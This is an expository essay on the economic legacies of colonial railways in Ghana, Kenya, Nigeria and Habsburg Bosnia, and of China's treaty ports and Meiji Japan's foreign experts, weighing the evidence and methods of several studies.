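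An invented example shows how this can sustain a town. Suppose that living in a town of $X$ thousand people is worth $10X - X^2$ to each resident, because extra neighbours at first bring jobs and customers and later mostly bring crowding. Life elsewhere is worth 16. An empty site is worth 0, so nobody moves there first, although a town of 8,000 would be worth 80 − 64 = 16, enough to keep its people. Now a railway adds 20 to the value of the site. The first settlers do better than they did elsewhere, and others follow until crowding brings the value down to 16, at about 10,400 people. When the line closes, the town shrinks only to 8,000, where living there is again worth 16, while an identical site that never had a railway stays empty.

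In this account, the railway did not need to follow the best route. If Griffith had stayed in office, Ghana's towns might now lie along the central route, and the country might be no richer or poorer.

Kenya is a harder test of persistence, because its railway towns lost many of their most skilled residents as well as their trains. The British built the main line across Kenya between 1896 and 1901 to connect Uganda, which was relatively prosperous but landlocked, to the port of Mombasa. Jedwab and colleagues calculated the cheapest route from the construction costs of the time and the slopes that locomotives could climb, and it closely matched the real one. The line missed heavily populated areas, and critics called it the "Lunatic Express".

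The railway in Kenya had almost no local freight to carry, so the colonial government took land and offered it to European settlers, who most wanted plots near the track. Coffee and tea growing spread along the line. Between 1901 and 1962, both Africans and Europeans came to live closer to the railway, though this effect weakened with distance and disappeared after 30 km. Skilled Europeans and Asians, mostly traders in the case of the Asians, settled mainly in towns within 10 km. A larger share of export income presumably went to settlers than in Ghana, where African farmers had grown the export crop, and some of the Africans who moved towards the line had probably lost land to settlers.

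Kenya became independent in 1963, and the European population and much of the Asian population left. The railway towns were still ahead of the rest of Kenya in 2009, which suggests that their lead did not depend on these people's skills.

Jedwab and colleagues tested four explanations for why the colonial pattern of settlement persisted. New African leaders might have kept it because it made the country easier to control, but the evidence did not support this. Roads had not simply replaced the railway along the same routes either. Hospitals and schools explained part of the persistence, since railway towns had more of them at independence. Jedwab and colleagues argue that coordination explains the rest. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for hospitals and schools, because they mostly have to infer coordination from what the other explanations do not account for.

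The towns' survival could mean that Africans had learned the work that Europeans and Asians used to do. It could also mean that migrants kept arriving because towns had the jobs and hospitals, whoever held the skilled posts. Only the first would count as a gain in local capability. Because the comparison is between places within Kenya, it would also miss any harm that the loss of skilled people did to the whole country.

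### Nigeria's north and south

The railway brought much less benefit where people already had good transport. Fogel made the same argument about American railroads, but he relied on hypothetical canals that Americans would have dug without them. In southern Nigeria, rivers and creeks already linked the ports, and people kept using them after the railway opened. Southerners had traded with Europe for centuries, and between 1900 and 1904 the south exported an average of 176,511 tons of palm produce a year.

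Northern Nigeria exported 475 tons a year of its main crop, groundnuts. Most people there lived more than 600 km from a seaport, the rivers were navigable for only part of the year, and the Niger had dangerous rapids. Tin from the mines at Jos took 35 days to reach the coast by road. Much of the region's trade went north by caravan across the Sahara to cities such as Tripoli.

The colonial government built most of Nigeria's railway network between 1898 and 1930, mainly to carry farm exports. *On the Dispensability of New Transportation Technologies* (Okoye, Pongou and Yokossi, 2016) measures the network's lasting effects as of 2008. It uses a national survey of people in 845 localities to compare those living within 20 km of a railway with others in the same state, controlling for ethnic group, soil, climate and nearby Christian missions.

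In the north, people near the line had about two more years of schooling, were 18 percentage points more likely to be literate and 20 points more likely to live in a town, and had wealthier households. In the south the differences were close to zero. As a check, Okoye and colleagues drew straight lines between the major towns the railway was meant to connect and used distance from those lines as an instrumental variable, leaving out the major towns. The results were much the same, apart from some signs of greater wealth and television watching in the south that other tests did not support.

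Freight costs explain the contrast well. Okoye and colleagues calculated the cost of sending each region's main crops to the coast between 1945 and 1949.

| Crop | Region | Rail compared with river | Rail compared with road | Share of exports sent by rail, 1931–1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundnuts | North | 4% cheaper | 65% cheaper | 96% |
| Cotton | North | 50% cheaper | 75% cheaper | 81% |
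| Palm oil | South | 119% dearer | 58% dearer | 31% |
| Cocoa | South | 15% dearer | 60% dearer | 26% |

The gap for groundnuts is so small because the river figures for the north assume that goods first went by rail to the river port of Baro. Farmers in southern Nigeria avoided the trains even though the government subsidised them. The share of cocoa going by rail there fell from about a third in 1931 to almost nothing by 1950, whereas in Ghana the railway had helped make cocoa the main export.

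These costs date from the late 1940s, when "road" transport probably often meant a lorry. Porters would have been much more expensive, so the south may have gained some of its advantage after the railway arrived. But export figures for the whole period show the same pattern. Exports of palm produce grew 1.9 percent a year between 1900 and 1949, while groundnut exports from the north grew 13.8 percent a year, to 268,409 tons.

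The south has most of the old cities and the oil, and missionaries long influenced its schools, so Okoye and colleagues tested several explanations other than transport. Leaving out the oil-producing states made no difference. Where a railway ran near an early city, people still had better outcomes on most measures, so the south's older cities do not seem to explain why it did not gain from railways. Mission stations raised schooling in both regions, which suggests that schooling in the south was not already too high to improve. When they grouped people across the country by distance from a port, the effect of the railway appeared only beyond about 300 km. They concede that they cannot rule out every other difference between the regions.

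Nigeria's railways also moved some trade from other places. The government founded Port Harcourt in 1913 as the terminus of the eastern line because it had a deep harbour and easy access inland. By the 1930s it was Nigeria's second-largest port, having taken trade from older ports nearby such as Bonny and Opobo. In the north, some of the new exports used to cross the Sahara, and officials openly hoped to win the trade in hides away from Tripoli. A comparison of Nigerian districts does not include the business that merchants on the caravan routes lost.

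The railway does not seem to have drawn resources away from the districts just beyond its reach, though. Nationally, people living 20 to 40 km from the track had about a third of a year less schooling than people more than 80 km away, but the difference could be due to chance.

Foreign control does not appear to explain the railways' effects. Almost 40 percent of the people near a railway lived by a line that Nigeria completed in 1964, four years after independence, and Okoye and colleagues found no consistent difference between the effects of that line and those of the colonial ones. The purpose of a line may have mattered more. Places on lines built to carry minerals did worse on schooling, literacy and wealth than places on lines built for political reasons, which would be expected if mines had few links to the people around them. But the differences did not appear in the other outcomes,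 and most of the estimates were imprecise.

### Crop yields near old lines

Farm yields were also still higher near the old railways in 2000 and 2010. Berha (2025), in *The Persistent Legacy*, compared about 47,800 squares of land, each roughly 10 km across, in 24 African countries. Squares within 20 km of an old line had yields about 3 percent higher than squares 20 to 40 km away, and about 8 percent higher than squares near placebo lines. The 8 percent figure is probably closer to the full effect, because the squares 20 to 40 km away may also have benefited from the railway.

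Colonial governments chose some routes for their good land, but about 68 percent of the track served military or mining purposes, and Berha found higher yields along those lines too. Places near the railways were also naturally no better suited to crops than the places Berha compared them with.

Berha measures yield as the value of the harvest per hectare, so a farmer can raise it by switching from maize to cocoa without growing more tons. Much of the railway effect seems to have come from such switching, since it fell by about half when Berha controlled for the share of land under cash crops such as cocoa, cotton and oil palm. Farmers along the old lines had bought equipment and learned to handle these crops, and buyers and cooperatives had grown up around them, so switching back would have been costly even after the trains stopped. Places near old railways also have more paved roads today,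 but controlling for roads hardly changed the result.

The yield data need some caution because officials collect crop statistics for whole districts or countries, and researchers then use a model to spread the totals over small squares. Berha treats the errors from this process as random, but they would not be random if the model relied on anything that railways had also changed, such as where people live. Satellite measurements also show greener vegetation in the squares near railways. This makes it less likely that the higher yields there are purely a data error, though greenness is only a rough guide to the value of a harvest.

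### Industry and engineering skill

The railway towns did not become industrial. Okoye and colleagues note that African cities in general have not industrialised as cities elsewhere did, although the railway towns are better off than the countryside around them. Their Nigerian figures fit this. Nationwide, people living near a railway were 7.4 percentage points less likely to work in farming, but only 1.6 points more likely to have a professional job with a wage. Most of the shift out of farming must have been into other work, probably mostly trade and services. The figures don't show how many people worked in factories.

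Exporting raw crops created little need for local industry. Traders shipped cocoa as beans, and foreign manufacturers did most of the work of turning them into chocolate. Ghanaian farmers evidently learned very well what they needed to know about trees, fermentation and prices, but few of these skills would have helped them repair an engine or build a factory. A colony could become the world's largest cocoa exporter without training many engineers.

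There is little evidence on who learned to run the railways, since these economists set out to explain where people live and what they grow. In Kenya, skilled Europeans and Asians clustered around the line until independence. The railways may have declined afterwards partly because colonial governments had trained so few Africans to manage and maintain them, a pattern also seen in India for much of the colonial period. But lorries were already taking traffic away, and Nigeria's railway had needed subsidies even under the British, so a well-trained local staff might have slowed the decline without preventing it.

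African governments have since returned to building railways, and by 2017 they were planning several large lines, including a $14 billion railway from Mombasa through Kampala to Kigali in Rwanda. Chinese firms had a leading role in such projects. Jedwab and colleagues see "striking similarities" with the railways Europeans built there a century earlier. They expect new lines to do most for poor, remote regions with high transport costs and good economic potential, and less for places that colonial railways already opened up.

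## Railways in Habsburg Bosnia

Bosnia in the 1870s was poor and mountainous and had hardly any track, so Jedwab and colleagues would expect a railway to do a lot of good there. Some settlements did gain for a while, but others lost craft work. Railways seem to have done harm in parts of Bosnia, whereas in southern Nigeria the railway had mostly made no difference.

*Why railways fail* (Neubert and Nikolić, 2026) studies Bosnia under Austro-Hungarian rule. Donaldson measured only farm income in India, but Neubert and Nikolić counted the people who lived from non-farm work, so weavers who gave up their looms affect their results.

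### Two widths of track

In 1878 Austria-Hungary, a union of two states under one Habsburg emperor, occupied the Ottoman territory of Bosnia and Herzegovina (Bosnia for short), and it stayed until 1918. Donia (2013), in *Bosnia and Herzegovina: The Proximate Colony in the Twilight of Empire*, points out that this colony was unusual because it bordered its coloniser along two-thirds of its frontier. It was otherwise typical, in that officials mostly treated it as a source of raw materials and a market for manufactured goods.

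Bosnia already had one railway, which ran 101.6 km from Dobrljin, near the Austro-Hungarian border, to Banja Luka. It was part of a line the Ottomans had planned from Constantinople, a project the financier Maurice de Hirsch took on in 1869. According to Juzbašić's history of Bosnian railway building, *Izgradnja željeznica u Bosni i Hercegovini u svjetlu austrougarske politike* (1974), Hirsch had to promise to finish the Banja Luka section early so that the Vienna stock exchange would list the project's securities. Hungary wanted the main line to pass through Serbia instead, and Hirsch never built the rest of the Bosnian route.

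The Banja Luka line opened in 1873 with the 1.435 m gauge standard on Europe's main lines. A line from Sisak connected it to the Hungarian network in 1882. According to Juzbašić's *Bosnia and Herzegovina in Austro-Hungarian policy of railways building towards the East*, Hungary agreed to this link only after securing its main route through Belgrade and its railways' interest in the traffic between Bosnia and the port of Rijeka.

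The new rulers built their lines inside Bosnia with rails only 0.76 m apart. Kežić (2024), in *The Bosnian and Serbian Narrow-Gauge Railways*, traces this to an accident. In 1878 the army needed a railway quickly to move troops against local resistance, and its Bavarian contractor happened to have 0.76 m track in storage in Romania. The first 189 km, from Bosanski Brod to Zenica, were ready in June 1879. The Ministry of War later asked a commission of experts which gauge Bosnia should use. Most of them chose standard gauge, but the government rejected their advice because of the cost.

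Neither Austria nor Hungary would pay for the railways, so the empire lent Bosnia the money and secured the debt on 60 years of Bosnian timber. Bosnians also paid for two military lines, one along the Adriatic coast and one to the Serbian border, which ran at a loss. When Benjamin Kállay, who governed Bosnia from 1882 to 1903, tried to build a line to the port of Split, the Hungarian government blocked the project to protect its own interests. By 1918 the state's narrow-gauge network was 1,076 km long. Kežić calls it the only complete network of its kind in Europe.

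The difference in gauge worked rather like a customs duty. Wagons couldn't run on both widths of track, so workers had to move goods between trains wherever the two systems met. This protected producers in the narrow-gauge towns by making it more expensive for factories elsewhere in the empire to sell there, but it also made it more expensive for those towns to sell abroad. Neither effect applied to places on the Banja Luka line.

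### 4,500 settlements

Neubert and Nikolić used the censuses of 1885, 1895 and 1910 to track the share of people in each of more than 4,500 settlements who did not live from farming. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, Bosnia had 1,336,091 people in 1885 and 1,898,044 in 1910. If the settlements cover nearly the whole country, they averaged fewer than 300 people each in 1885. In a village of that size, a cobbler's family of six would have been about 2 percent of the population.

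To separate the railway's effect from the planners' choices, Neubert and Nikolić used the cheapest routes between the towns planners wanted to connect as an instrumental variable. Fenske and colleagues used a similar method in India. The method relies on the villages between those towns, which economists call "inconsequential units" because nobody built the line to serve them.

This method has a weakness in a mountainous country because the cheapest path usually follows a valley, and valleys tend to have better soil and older roads. A valley village may have traded more and bought more imports even without trains. Unless the comparison accounts for these differences, their effects will be mistaken for effects of the railway.

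The selection problem is less serious than usual for the Banja Luka line. If Hirsch built it to satisfy the stock exchange and as the first piece of a route to Constantinople, he is unlikely to have chosen its location because nearby crafts were about to decline.

### Craftsmen who went back to farming

Work outside farming declined in settlements with a direct connection to the imperial railways. Neubert and Nikolić conclude that craftsmen returned to agriculture because they could not compete with goods from the rest of the empire. *Why railways fail* (Neubert and Nikolić 2025), an earlier version of the paper, attributes this decline specifically to the normal-gauge lines and describes it as deindustrialisation.

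Cheap transport that helps a farmer sell grain also helps a distant factory sell cloth. In an invented village, weavers make and sell 200 pieces of cloth a year. Each piece sells for 10 crowns and uses 4 crowns of yarn, so the weavers earn 1,200 crowns. Factory cloth brought by cart costs 11 crowns, and few people buy it. Then a railway lowers its price to 7. The weavers could match that price, but they would earn only 600 crowns, so they switch to farming, which pays 800.

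The weavers have lost 400 crowns a year. The other villagers save 3 crowns on each of their 100 pieces, or 300 crowns, so the village as a whole is 100 crowns worse off. The neighbouring villages, which never had weavers, also save 300 crowns. Taken together, all the villages are 200 crowns better off, though the place that used to have an industry is poorer. (As an inference about AI, countries that export services could face similar competition.)

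*The Hinterland on Display*, Geering's study of rural crafts in Galicia and Moravia, describes how railways, roads and steamships also pushed down the prices of handmade goods there in the late nineteenth century. Villages that specialised in a single product, such as wooden spoons, suffered most. *History of crafts in Sarajevo* (sarajevo.travel, 2015) dates the arrival of cheap factory goods to the occupation of 1878 and reports that they threatened most of the city's crafts. Sarajevo was on the narrow-gauge network, so the change of gauge can have given its crafts only partial protection.

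However, craftsmen might also return to farming because it has started to pay better, in which case a fall in craft work would be a sign that the railway had helped. Evidence from Bulgaria, another largely agricultural Balkan country, makes this a serious possibility. In *Railways and economic development in a late-developing agrarian economy*, Dichovski and Nikolić (2026) applied a similar method to Bulgarian settlements between 1880 and 1910 and found that railway access raised yields by about 120 kg per hectare for grain and 1,090 kg for cash crops. Population grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster, which adds up to about 16 percent over 25 years. Yield gains were larger in settlements farther from the main export ports.

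Both things could have happened in Bosnia at once. The gauge of the track can't show which mattered more, because normal gauge made it easier both to export crops and to import cloth. Craftsmen's incomes before and after could show this, but a census of occupations does not record them. Competition from imports is more likely to have been the main cause, given Donia's account of colonial trade, in which government policies held back Bosnian industry while subsidising manufacturers in Austria and Hungary.

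The Banja Luka line was also short and ran through only one corner of the country, so anything else peculiar to that region could look like an effect of the railway. For example, the Habsburg government ran agricultural programmes around Banja Luka, as Priscilla Gonsalves described in a 1985 article. If these programmes drew people into farming, some of the decline in crafts may have had little to do with imports.

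### Factories and foreign workers

At first, work outside farming grew faster in places that the narrow-gauge network reached, mainly because factories opened there and foreign workers came to staff them. The growth then faded. *The Influence of German Settlers on the Formation and Development* (Gavrilović, Vasin and colleagues, 2018) traces, for example, the part that German settlers played in the early decades of the industrial town of Teslić. Much of the industry used Bosnia's forests, and one company, Steinbeis, built 338 km of private railway to bring out timber.

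Such a rise can happen with almost no change in local people's work. Suppose 30 of a village's 300 people, or 10 percent, live from something other than farming. A sawmill opens and brings in 60 foreign workers and relatives, which raises the share to 90 out of 360, or 25 percent, although no villager has changed jobs. Villagers may still gain by selling food or renting rooms to the newcomers. But if the sawmill employs none of them, they have little chance to learn the trade, and the village loses those skills when the foreigners leave.

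### Migration and timing

Migration could also explain the decline in crafts along the Banja Luka line. In the same village of 300, the non-farming share would fall from 10 to 6 percent if 12 people from craft families took up farming. It would also fall to about 6 percent if those 12 people moved away or if 200 farmers moved in. Only the first case fits Neubert and Nikolić's explanation.

Emigration from Bosnia was probably too small to explain much of the decline. Palairet (1993) notes in *The Habsburg Industrial Achievement in Bosnia-Hercegovina, 1878–1914* that recorded departures reached 10,000 a year, about 0.5 percent of the population, only in 1910. Almost all of those leaving were Muslims going to Turkey. Some must have been craftsmen, since Sarajevo's guilds had members of every faith, but fewer people left in most years.

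Movement within Bosnia is harder to rule out. A cobbler who left Banja Luka for a factory town on the narrow-gauge line would lower the non-farming share in one place and raise it in the other, so the comparison would count the move twice. One useful check is the number of farmers in each settlement. If craftsmen took up farming, it should have risen by about as much as the number of craftsmen fell.

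Three censuses over 25 years are also a short record. By the first census, in 1885, the Banja Luka line had been open for twelve years and connected to Hungary for three, so the data don't cover its villages before the railway. If imports had already ruined some craftsmen by then, a comparison starting that year understates the damage. The military line to the Serbian border, by contrast, opened in 1906, only four years before the last census.

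The short record is a bigger problem for the claim that the gains were temporary. Three censuses give only two intervals in which to see growth speed up and then slow down, and a few bad years around 1910 could look like a lasting change. New industries may also take decades to replace old crafts, so a study that stops in 1910 could record the losses but miss part of the recovery. In Ghana and Kenya, researchers could follow railway towns for about a century, and the towns stayed ahead. But the short record alone can't easily explain why crafts declined near one kind of track while factories opened near the other, because the same censuses cover both.

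### Schools and law enforcement

The growth in non-farm work lasted longer where people had more education and where the authorities enforced the law more strongly. Neubert and Nikolić conclude that a railway brings lasting gains only where such conditions already exist.

Schooling may matter because a sawmill needs clerks and foremen who can read, and if local people can do those jobs, its owner has less need to bring in foreigners. People with some schooling can also find other work or start a business when a factory closes. Law enforcement may matter because a merchant who fears theft, or can't make a customer pay, has less reason to open a warehouse beside the station.

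Whether schools and policing caused the difference is less certain. The cheapest-route method accounts for where the railway went, but not for why some villages had schools and others didn't. Schools tend to be in places that already have traders and officials, and those places might have made better use of a railway even without the schools. It also matters whether the schools came before the railway, since in India railways themselves raised literacy.

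Few Bosnians had much schooling. According to *Bosnia and Hercegovina*, a history by the European industrial heritage network ERIH, close to two-thirds of the population still could not read and write at the end of the 1930s.

The colonial government did try to help craftsmen. It opened workshops for carpet weaving and embroidery in Sarajevo, and the city had a crafts school from 1893. sarajevo.travel credits these measures with saving the traditional crafts. Vienna set up similar schools elsewhere in the empire, and Geering describes how Marianne Hainisch, a campaigner for women's education in Austria, objected in 1899 to training women in trades that could not compete with machines. She wanted women to have access to all kinds of education, including universities. Such access would probably have done more for local capability than teaching people to make carpets by hand.

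Bosnia as a whole may still have grown richer under Habsburg rule. Palairet, in *The Balkan Economies c. 1800-1914*, argues that the Balkan countries were probably poorer and less productive in 1914 than in the 1860s, and that Bosnia was the exception. Settlements near the Banja Luka line could have fallen behind other Bosnian settlements while the country grew richer. But the national average also includes the foreigners who had settled in Bosnia, and their wages would raise it even if the existing population earned no more.

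## China's treaty ports and Meiji Japan

Unlike India, the Gold Coast and Bosnia, which had foreign rulers, China in the nineteenth century kept its own emperor and officials. But after losing a war, it had to let foreigners trade, run their own courts and eventually collect customs duties in its ports. Japan also opened to trade under threat of war, but Japanese officials and companies still decided where railways were built, who ran them and what schools taught. Historians often compare the two countries when they ask whether foreign control slows learning, because both were trying to learn the same Western technology at about the same time.

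### How the treaty ports worked

Before 1842, China's Qing dynasty let European merchants trade at only one port, Canton (now Guangzhou). Britain went to war after Chinese officials destroyed opium that traders had brought in without the emperor's consent. It won, and the Treaty of Nanjing opened four more ports: Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai. Other Western countries demanded similar rights, and later treaties added more ports. By 1915 China had opened 48 ports under treaties and another 44 voluntarily.

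Foreigners in the treaty ports paid low import duties and later gained the right to set up firms. A Briton accused of a crime or sued over a debt went before the British consul, who judged the case under British law. This arrangement, called extraterritoriality, lasted until 1943. From 1854 foreigners also ran the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, which collected duties on foreign trade and passed them to the Qing government after deducting its own costs.

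From 1854, Chinese families fleeing the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war, moved into Shanghai's foreign-run International Settlement. By 1917, 96 percent of its residents were Chinese, according to Keller and Shiue's *Capital Markets and Colonial Institutions in China* (2014).

### Growth when China was open

*The Legacies of Forced Freedom* (Jia 2014) tests historians' earlier view that the ports were too few to matter much in so large a country. It follows prefectures, administrative districts roughly the size of a small province, from the middle of the eighteenth century to the present. It compares prefectures that became treaty ports with their neighbours, and includes only those on the coast or the Yangtze River so that a port such as Shanghai is not compared with a town in the mountains.

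China was nearly closed to Western trade before 1842, open for the next century, largely closed again under central planning, and open once more after 1978. If treaty ports had simply been better places to live, they should have grown faster in all four periods. Population grew faster in prefectures after they became treaty ports, and the former treaty ports also grew faster than similar places when China reopened. Jia's evidence suggests that migration and the growth of particular sectors account for part of their advantage.

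But a deep harbour gives a city little advantage in a country that doesn't trade, so a naturally good port would also do well in open periods and lose its lead in closed ones, whoever had run it in 1850. Government policy may explain some of the growth after 1978. In the 1980s the government picked fourteen coastal cities for special trade zones, all of them former treaty ports or close to one. Part of the ports' faster population growth was relocation, as in Ghana's cocoa districts, because people who moved to the ports had left somewhere else.

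### Chinese firms near foreign ones

Keller and Shiue (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War*, studied the effects of treaty ports and consulates during the nineteenth century itself. Because there are no reliable figures for regional income in China at that time, they used yearly records from 1821 to 1899 of Chinese-owned industrial firms, steam engines, interest rates and protests. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in prefectures with and without a treaty port or consulate.

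The firms Keller and Shiue counted were new kinds of business, at first mostly in trade and shipping and later in silk reeling and mining. By 1899 there were 356 of them, in 65 prefectures. Prefectures with a port or consulate had about 13 percent more firms, but this percentage is hard to interpret because most prefectures had none. Keller and Shiue add one to every count before calculating it, so for a prefecture that would otherwise have had no firms, the increase is about 0.14 of a firm, or one extra firm for every seven such prefectures. Another of their methods, better suited to data with many zeros, implies that prefectures with a port or consulate had more than eight times as many firms as they would have had otherwise. We can be fairly confident that foreign presence was associated with more Chinese industry, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

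Treaty ports probably encouraged Chinese business by letting people learn from foreign firms nearby. Once Keller and Shiue account for the number of foreign firms and banks in a prefecture, having a port or consulate makes no further difference to the number of Chinese firms. By 1899, 933 foreign firms were operating in the ports. A merchant in Shanghai could watch a foreign steamship company at work, hire away one of its clerks and start a rival. But foreign and Chinese businesses may have appeared together because both went to the places with the best prospects, even if neither learned from the other.

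Access to foreign buyers also seems to have mattered. Chinese firms multiplied most around ports that handled a large share of the country's exports. A port's share of imports made no clear difference after accounting for exports.

The Qing government had its own programme of industrial learning, the Self-Strengthening Movement, which set up arsenals, shipyards and other modern works from the 1860s. Prefectures with these projects also gained Chinese industrial firms, and controlling for the projects did not reduce the estimated effect of the treaty ports. China therefore also learned under its own officials, which makes the contrast with Japan less sharp.

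The industrial gains stayed close to the ports. Keller and Shiue found no effect on the number of firms in prefectures up to 150 km away and only weak evidence of one between 150 and 300 km. Shanghai alone had 27 percent of the steam engines and 36 percent of the industrial machinery in Chinese-owned firms by the end of the century.

### Interest rates up to 450 km away

The effects on borrowing costs spread much further. Historical records of interest rates in China are patchy, so Keller and Shiue worked them out from the price of grain. Grain is cheapest just after the harvest and gets dearer as stocks run down. A merchant who stores it ties up money that could otherwise be lent, so the price has to rise by enough to cover interest as well as storage:

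$$\frac{P_{\text{later}} - P_{\text{now}}}{P_{\text{now}}} = r + a + \frac{w}{P_{\text{now}}}$$

Here $P$ is the price of grain, $r$ is the interest rate on a safe loan, $a$ is the extra return lenders want for taking risk, and $w$ is the cost of storage. Suppose rice costs 100 in October and 107 in April, and storing it costs 3. The remaining 4 is the return on the money tied up in the rice for six months, or about 8 percent a year.

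By this measure, interest rates averaged 7.4 percent and were about 2.4 percentage points lower in prefectures with a port or consulate. When Keller and Shiue also allowed for effects on surrounding prefectures, the gap was 3.2 points, and it shrank with distance.

| Distance from the prefecture | Effect of a treaty port (percentage points) | Effect of a consulate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
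| Up to 150 km | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| 150 to 300 km | −1.1 | −0.8 (weak evidence) |
| 300 to 450 km | −0.8 (weak evidence) | no clear effect |
| 450 to 600 km | no clear effect | no clear effect |

About 87 percent of the prefectures in the sample were close enough to a port or consulate to be affected. Keller and Shiue did not find that rates fell in the ports and rose in neighbouring areas, which would have suggested that the ports had merely pulled in capital from those areas.

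They attribute the fall in interest rates to the foreign courts. A lender who expects a court to enforce the contract can accept a lower return. Taken separately, consulates lowered interest rates by 3.1 points and ports by 1.9. Rates also fell more around consulates whose countries used their legal privileges most fully, for example by running their own prisons in China. Chinese people used these courts indirectly. Many leased their land to foreigners so that any dispute would go to a consul, and by one estimate half of the property cases involved no real foreign interest. The number of foreign firms and banks in a prefecture was not associated with lower rates, which is evidence against the idea that foreigners simply brought more money to lend.

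Better transport might also produce this result. If a steamship can bring rice from another region in March, the local price will rise less over the winter, and the formula will give a lower interest rate even if lenders charge the same rate as before. Consulates had a larger effect than ports, which is some evidence against this explanation, but most consulates were in or near treaty ports, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

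"Lower" here means lower than in other prefectures. Interest rates in China as a whole rose from about 6 percent in the 1820s to about 9.5 percent in the last two decades of the century, probably because the country was becoming less secure.

### The customs service

*Circle of fortune* (Jin 2023) studies the legacy of the foreign-run Maritime Customs Service. The Service published its tax rates, kept European-style accounts, chose staff by examination and dismissed anyone caught taking bribes. Its head was nearly always British, and foreigners usually held the senior posts in each port. Chinese officials ran a separate Native Customs, which taxed trade carried on traditional Chinese vessels, under much looser rules.

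In 1900 an alliance of eight foreign powers defeated China after the Boxer uprising, an anti-foreign revolt, and demanded 450 million taels of silver, about $330 million. To make sure China paid, the Maritime Customs took over every Native Customs station within 50 *li* (about 25 km) of its own. From 1902 it ran 24 of these stations and 120 smaller branches by its own rules. Chinese officials kept control of stations a little further out.

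Jin compared 116 counties near the old Maritime Customs stations, 16 of which had a Native Customs station that changed hands. In satellite images from 2000 to 2010, those 16 counties were 48 percent brighter at night than the other 100. Brightness at night is a common proxy for economic activity where income data are poor. The 25 km rule supports a causal interpretation, because officials did not pick individual stations for their prospects. Jin got similar results using the share of each county inside the circles as an instrumental variable.

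Jin argues that the customs service left a habit of honest dealing. Firms in the affected counties seem to be less corrupt today. Local courts there also published fewer corruption cases after 2014, when China began requiring courts to put their judgments online, but a place with few published cases may have little corruption or may seldom prosecute it. Sixteen counties is also a small sample for a claim about local culture over a century that included a Japanese invasion, a revolution and three decades of central planning. The counties inside the circles were also closest to the ports, and the growth of those cities may have spread to them regardless of what customs officers did. Jin controls for distance to the nearest port, but that may not capture the whole effect.

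Jin and Jia seem to disagree about why former treaty ports are richer today. Keller and Shiue report that Jia ruled out Western institutions as the cause, while Jin thinks one of those institutions still matters. Both could be right if most of a port's advantage comes from trade and people, and the customs rules made a difference in the countryside nearby.

The case also shows that good administration does not guarantee local gain. Yearly receipts at the Native Customs station of Santuao rose from 11,000 taels before the takeover to 80,000 in 1906. The service was more efficient, but the powers had put it in charge so that the money would go towards paying them.

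### What the treaty-port studies leave out

Keller and Shiue tested the obvious objection to all this research, that foreigners chose the most promising places. Between 1776 and 1820, population grew more slowly in prefectures that later got a treaty port than in the rest, and interest rates before 1842 were about the same in both groups. Their results also held when they limited the analysis to the 59 prefectures that foreigners were most likely to choose, judging by location and earlier conditions.

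These checks account for the ports' past success, but foreigners cared about their future prospects. The mouth of the Yangtze was the natural place to load a steamship for London, but population figures from 1800 would not have reflected that advantage because the government banned such trade at the time. So the studies make a decent case that opening a port brought growth and a weaker case that foreigners had to run it. The best test would compare the treaty ports with the ports China opened itself, where Chinese officials stayed in charge. Keller and Shiue left the self-opened ports out of their analysis.

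The second objection is that comparisons between prefectures miss the costs that all of China bore. China could not set its own tariffs, so it could not protect new industries as the United States and Germany did. It also owed large indemnities after its defeats. The Boxer indemnity equaled almost six years of tax revenue at the 1884 level of 77 million taels, a figure cited in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025).

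Keller and Shiue tried to measure one political harm. They trained a computer model to find protests in the court's official records and sorted some 24,000 of them by type. Protests by secret societies, which were often hostile to the dynasty, were about 50 percent more common in prefectures within 150 km of a port or consulate than they would otherwise have been. Keller and Shiue take this as a sign that foreign intervention weakened the state's ability to govern. They don't try to weigh this harm against the extra firms or cheaper loans, and it is hard to see how anyone could compare them.

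Chinese leaders give the costs much more weight. In a 2021 speech, Xi Jinping described the period after the Opium War as one of "intense humiliation for the country". Keller and Shiue, who quote the speech, point out that China's own civil wars, above all the Taiping Rebellion, killed perhaps a thousand times more people than the Opium Wars did.

### Japan hires its teachers

Japan had treaty ports too. American warships arrived in 1853, and treaties signed over the next few years opened several Japanese ports, held down tariffs and gave foreigners their own courts. These courts lasted until 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911. But foreigners did not run Japan's customs service, and for most of this time they could do business only in and around the ports.

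In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and governed in the name of Emperor Meiji. The new government declared that it would seek knowledge throughout the world. It hired some 2,400 foreigners, who worked a combined 9,500 years in Japan, or about four years each. More than half of that time went to teaching or to the ministries that built railways, telegraphs, gas works and water systems. A Japanese purchasing agent, stressing that buying machines was not enough, called a foreign instructor a "live machine".

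Foreign employees cost about 2 percent of all government spending in 1876 and two-thirds of the public works budget in 1879, so the government had a strong reason to train replacements. In 1871 it founded an engineering college in Tokyo under a young Scot, Henry Dyer, where students read British manuals in English and spent long periods working in mines and companies. The same year it sent about a hundred officials and students to tour the West for two years.

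The Japanese government wanted to replace the foreigners it employed, whereas Europeans kept most of the senior posts on India's railways. It opened its first railway, from Tokyo to Yokohama, in 1872 with British engineers in charge, and less than twenty years later Japanese engineers could largely build and run railways on their own.

Japan took longer to make its own equipment. *Trading Locomotives* (Nakamura, 2025) reports that Japanese factories began to mass-produce large locomotives only just before the First World War, about forty years after the first line opened. India, however, was still importing most of its locomotives decades later. Nakamura credits engineers educated in Japan for the country's success, and adds that Japan then sent locomotives to its colonies and other places under its influence. Japan's railways in those places were also foreign-controlled infrastructure, with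 Japanese officials and firms as the foreign party.

Nobody has measured how much the hired experts added to Japanese growth. They worked mainly in national ministries and colleges, so researchers cannot compare districts that had them with districts that did not. The nearest evidence concerns their students. Juhász and colleagues describe Serguey Braguinsky's study of cotton mills in the 1890s, which found that mills with at least one college-trained engineer blended their cotton differently, got more output from the same inputs and earned higher returns. But mills that were already doing well may have been the ones that could afford engineers.

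### Railways, bigger firms and steam engines

Japan's railway network grew from 185 km in 1882 to 3,011 km in 1892. The government had run short of money, so it let private companies build most of the new track and offered them guaranteed returns, which had also drawn British investors to India. But Japanese companies sold their shares and bonds in Japan, so any payments under the guarantee stayed in the country. The government identified which lines companies could bid for, and it bought the main ones in 1906 and 1907.

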